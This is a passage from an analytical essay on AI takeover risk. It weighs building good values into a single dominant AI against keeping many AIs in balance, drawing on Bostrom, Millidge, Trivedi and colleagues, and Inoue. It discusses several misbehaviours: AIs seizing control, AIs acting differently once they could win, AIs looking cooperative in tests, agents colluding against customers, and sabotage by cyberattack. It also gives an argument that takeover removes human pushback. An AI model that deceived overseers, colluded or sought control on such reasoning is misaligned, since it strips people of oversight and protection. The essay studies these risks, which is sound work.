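Kornai accepts that the thesis largely fits what we know of ourselves, but notes that higher intelligence is correlated with less crime among people. He also argues that if Gewirth's argument were free of errors, it would override the thesis for any AI able to understand it. The correlation with crime is weak evidence about AIs because people share many instincts, and more intelligent people may also have more to lose by breaking the law. The pattern could disappear in an agent with different motives and nothing to fear.

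Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, have a more general reply. A superintelligence should be better than people at discovering truths of every kind, including moral ones. Some philosophers also think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motive to avoid it. If both claims are correct, a superintelligence would have some motive to treat people as it should.

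Many realists reject the claim about motives because they think someone could know what is right without being motivated to do it. Even if the claim is true, the motive might be too weak to matter. A motive worth 10 points would not stop an agent from taking over if it expected to gain 1,000. Bostrom argued that even if moral truths would motivate every fully rational agent, an agent might be superb at choosing means to its ends and still lack some other part of full rationality. Seizing control takes skill at prediction and planning, which such an agent could have.

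A realist might doubt that an agent could understand everything else so well and not understand morality. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence either way. But the realist's hope also depends on what the moral truth is. Kornai himself imagines AIs that conclude, on moral grounds, that it would be best to do away with all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start again.

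## Should values be built in, or should domination be prevented?

If a dominant agent might know that it was doing wrong and do it anyway, people can't rely on moral truth for protection. They would have to act before the takeover, by trying either to give good values to any agent that might take control or to stop any agent from taking control. Which is better depends partly on what they need norms to do.

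### What norms would be needed for

A norm of honesty lets each of the two traders count on the other's good behaviour without checking every sack of grain. A dominant agent could make others just as predictable by force. It may therefore need no norms to reach its goals, except perhaps among copies of itself that want different things.

The people in a dominant agent's power need its goals to include their interests and keep including them, which is not exactly the same as needing a norm.

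Several powerful agents living side by side would need norms for the same reason as the traders. None of them could force the rest to behave, so without shared rules they might waste resources on weapons or ruin something they all relied on. But like norms among an AI's copies, these rules might not cover anyone weaker.

### The case for one agent with good values

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that many independent powers might never solve. It could prevent arms races, which are expensive even if they never lead to war, and a race to colonise space that would consume resources everyone could have used.

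*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a slower danger. Bostrom imagines a society of uploads, which are human minds running on computers. To save effort, they hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so competition gradually eliminates them. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society with no conscious members. In another version, the workers are conscious but have no time for friendship, art or play.

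Even a small difference in efficiency would eventually leave one group far larger than another. Suppose two groups start out equal. One puts everything into growth and doubles every day. The other spends a tenth of its effort on things it values, so it grows a tenth more slowly. After 66 days, the second group makes up only 1% of the total. If doubling took 20 years instead, reaching that point would take about 1,300 years.

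Bostrom doubts that anyone could stop ruthless competitors from appearing, since they could arise through ordinary learning, and some people would happily become like that now. He would instead change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising fuller lives. A country that did this alone would fall behind rivals that didn't, so he concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could do it. He sees no strong reason to rule out the bleak future, though he doesn't claim it will happen.

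*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry that AI systems that don't prioritise gaining power will probably lose influence to those that do. The traders' rivalry keeps them honest, but it can also put anyone who uses resources to be kind at a disadvantage. An agent with no rivals wouldn't face that disadvantage if it wanted to be kind.

### Why a mistake could be permanent

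Bostrom accepts the objection that everything then depends on one agent. A failed singleton would have no outside check and no better-run neighbours to supply useful technology or a model for reform. A good singleton might preserve some of these benefits by keeping a variety of societies within its borders, but a bad one would have little reason to do so.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) contrasts a future with one supreme AI and a future with many AIs of roughly equal power. The developers of a supreme AI have one chance to get its values right. He argues that people have solved almost no hard problems without learning from failed attempts. Researchers asked in 2015 to make GPT-4 behave well without ever seeing it would hardly have known where to begin. By practising on earlier models, developers later found methods that worked reasonably well. With many AIs, a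 flawed one matters less because better ones will soon replace it.

Developers could also practise on weaker systems before building a singleton. But an AI might behave differently once it could win, and practice on weaker systems may not reveal this. A world of many AIs would have the same problem if one of them suddenly found a way to overpower the others.

Building in values also raises the question of whose values to use. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* points out that a perfectly aligned AI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with, who may be thoughtless or malicious. If the AI could dominate humanity, those people could use it to do so. Good values would therefore have to include concern for people with no say in how developers build the AI.

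Trying to create a good singleton might also start a war. Like a declining state, anyone who thinks a rival is about to take over the world has reason to attack first. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* points out that this belief would be dangerous even if nobody could build an AI capable of this.

### The case against designing for a world that does not react

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the usual way of building AI neglects other agents from the start. They criticise three assumptions:

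- The world behaves the same way whatever the AI does.
- The world in which people use the AI will resemble its training data.
- The AI is a lone optimiser, and other agents are part of the scenery, to be predicted like the weather.

They call the last assumption "singleton framing", but it concerns how designers think about an AI, not whether the AI rules the world. They also use "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition.

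Their opening example is set on a Friday night in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI systems make fake restaurant bookings to guarantee their users a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist. Each AI does its own job perfectly, but hundreds of people can't get dinner even though there are empty tables in restaurants that are officially full.

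Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining", because the more an AI exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason it gives them to change that behaviour. In simplified form, the effect of exploiting the pattern a little more is

a − hs,

where a is what the AI would gain if nobody reacted, s is how much others adapt, and h is how much each unit of adaptation hurts the AI. Suppose a is 10 and h is 4. If others adapt by 2 units, the AI still gains 2 points. If they adapt by 3 units, it loses 2, although its historical data predicted a gain of 10. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable AIs to provoke stronger reactions, so greater capability might make the problem worse.

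Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very intelligent AI could not predict how everyone would react, because no past data can show what people will do in a world that contains this AI. People may also react to the prediction itself, as traders do when they learn of a pattern in share prices and trade on it until it disappears. If the AI models people who are modelling the AI, it has to stop after some number of steps, and at that point it is treating them as fixed again.

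They add that even perfect prediction would not replace participation, because an open society needs decisions that people can challenge. People who can't object to a decision can't supply facts that only they know, and they may refuse to go along with it even if it is correct. An AI can also change what people want, so the preferences it satisfies may be ones it taught them.

Trivedi and colleagues also dispute the claim that one well-designed AI would be safer than a crowd of AIs that nobody understands. They argue that the single AI would still have to deal with people and institutions that react to it, and that there would be no backup if its values were slightly wrong. They also doubt that competition would weed out uncooperative AIs, because reciprocity breaks down when partners can't recognise each other, and a company can retrain an AI or run it under another name.

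They also don't think that training an AI to be helpful is enough, because a capable model may learn to look cooperative in tests. They want developers to test AIs against opponents that adapt, design institutions alongside the AIs, and protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

### Would the argument survive a takeover?

The argument assumes that others can adapt and that their adaptation affects the AI. Full domination removes both conditions. If people can't change their behaviour, s is zero, and if they can change it but can't affect the AI, h is zero. Either way, the AI gains the full 10 points from each further step.

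The assumptions that Trivedi and colleagues criticise would then be much closer to the truth. An agent that controls what people do has less need to predict their behaviour, and if it can ignore their objections, it doesn't need them to see its decisions as legitimate. An AI that understood the self-undermining problem might even see it as a reason to take over, since a takeover would stop people from disrupting its plans.

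This doesn't refute Trivedi and colleagues, who say they are concerned with settings where people and other systems push back strongly. Their title may also be right about a dominant AI for a different reason, since an agent that had learned to treat others as part of the environment would probably not start consulting them once it no longer had to. But their argument gives such an agent no reason to change.

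Even without a takeover, people could also lose the ability to push back against an AI. Trivedi and colleagues describe junior radiologists who learn to read scans with an AI's help and never learn to catch its mistakes. The AI then learns from their approval. There is evidence that satellite navigation, a simpler tool, has a similar effect, with regular users forming weaker mental maps. A hospital whose doctors couldn't work without an AI would find it hard to refuse whatever the AI did.

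### Would several AIs protect people?

The Foresight Institute hopes to preserve a system in which every agent is only a small player. Each agent would then have an interest in upholding the rules, because they let it benefit from everyone else's work. The model is the United States Constitution, whose designers set institutions against each other because they were trying to avoid tyranny rather than find an ideal ruler.

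*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) compares such futures using Aristotle's classification of governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit.

| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One: a singleton | Monarchy under a philosopher king | Tyranny |
| A few: competing AIs or their owners | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many: a network of AIs, people and organisations that need each other | Polity, or constitutional government | Mob rule |

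Inoue expects a few competing AIs to become an oligarchy unless they can agree on something like a stronger version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Inoue prefers the network future because AIs that relied on the network would want to keep it stable.

Every arrangement in the table has a good and a bad form, so the number of rulers doesn't determine whose interests count. The network looks safest mainly because Inoue assumes its members depend on each other. If the AIs came to need each other's work but not people's, they could keep the network running and leave people out.

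The most serious difficulty for the plural view is that repeated dealings might well lead several powerful AIs to cooperate, but in ways that might harm people. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which AI sellers learned to cooperate at their customers' expense. In some, pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and in others, agents divided markets between them.

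Powerful AIs might make a much larger deal of the same kind. Millidge suggests that AIs in a stalemate could agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. If people still held 1% of that power and took part in the deal, they might get 1% of the universe, which would be an enormous amount. If people had already lost their power, the AIs would have no reason to include them.

Weaker parties might do better by joining an alliance early. Bostrom suggests that if AIs and uploads went to war, rival alliances might compete for members. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently, weaker members of the winning side might secure lasting protection. People would need a way to check that their allies were bound.

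The AIs might also fail to cooperate and destroy much of what people need. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that one AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a whole group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, because the result depends on whether people can hold those in control to account.

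Plurality therefore protects people mainly when enough of the AIs care about or need them. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with the same independent chance of having good values. The table compares them with a single dominant AI. In the third column, any six good AIs can contain the rest. In the last, attack is so easy that one bad AI is enough to cause disaster.

| Chance that an AI has good values | Good outcome with one dominant AI | Good outcome if six good AIs are enough | Good outcome if all ten must be good |
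|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 97% | 11% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 17% | 0.01% |

Having ten AIs instead of one helps a great deal when developers usually get values right and good AIs can contain bad ones. It makes things worse when most AIs have bad values or attack is easy. The chances of each AI having bad values are also unlikely to be independent. If all ten developers used the same flawed training method, their AIs would share the same flaw, and the extra AIs would add no protection.

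### What takeoff speed and the balance of attack would change

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps by improving itself. Millidge argues that a leader can pull away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, everyone improves at the same rate, and the strengths of allies add together.

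| Time for capability to double | Leader's strength relative to one rival | Equal rivals needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 times | 3 |
| Three months | 4 times | 5 |
| One month | 64 times | 65 |
| One week | about 67 million times | about 67 million |

Millidge compares the slower cases to strategy games such as Civilization. A player with a small lead over computer opponents usually grows until nobody can stop them, but human opponents tend to form an alliance against the leader. He acknowledges that alliances form more easily in a game, where players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning.

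The balance between attack and defence affects how many allies the weaker side needs. If an attacker must be three times as strong as the defenders combined, two allies can hold off a leader four times as strong as either of them. If an attacker needs only a third of the defenders' combined strength, holding off the same leader takes 13 allies. Millidge thinks a cyberattack that sabotaged rivals' training would be the fastest way to turn a short lead into control. Defence generally seems to have the advantage in computer security, but he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attack. Gaining power through elections or business would probably take too long in a race measured in months.

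In January 2026, he leaned weakly towards expecting a future with many AIs. Training a new model commonly took three to six months, and each improvement seemed to need more resources than the last. But he warned that this evidence might reflect how companies build AI rather than what an AI could do for itself, especially if it could learn new skills without retraining.

A fast takeoff, a long lead and easy attack would strengthen the case for getting values right first, because one agent might take control whatever anyone else did. A slow takeoff, a close race and strong defences would favour plurality, since people could learn from mistakes and good AIs could contain bad ones. If attack is easy but the race is close, neither approach looks safe, because nobody has a secure lead and everyone has reason to strike first. Even in a slow takeoff with strong defences, the gradual competition Bostrom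 describes could erode what people value.

A policy can look good on one view and bad on the other. Defences that stop a bad AI from taking over also stop a good AI from disarming its bad rivals. Helping a second developer catch up makes it harder for the leader to dominate, but may also push both to spend less time on values.

Even if domination is prevented on Earth, Millidge expects a second chance for it when AIs can send self-copying probes to other stars. Wars over such distances seem to favour the defender, so whoever settles a region first will probably keep it. An AI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could end up with nearly everything, even if it never defeated them on Earth.
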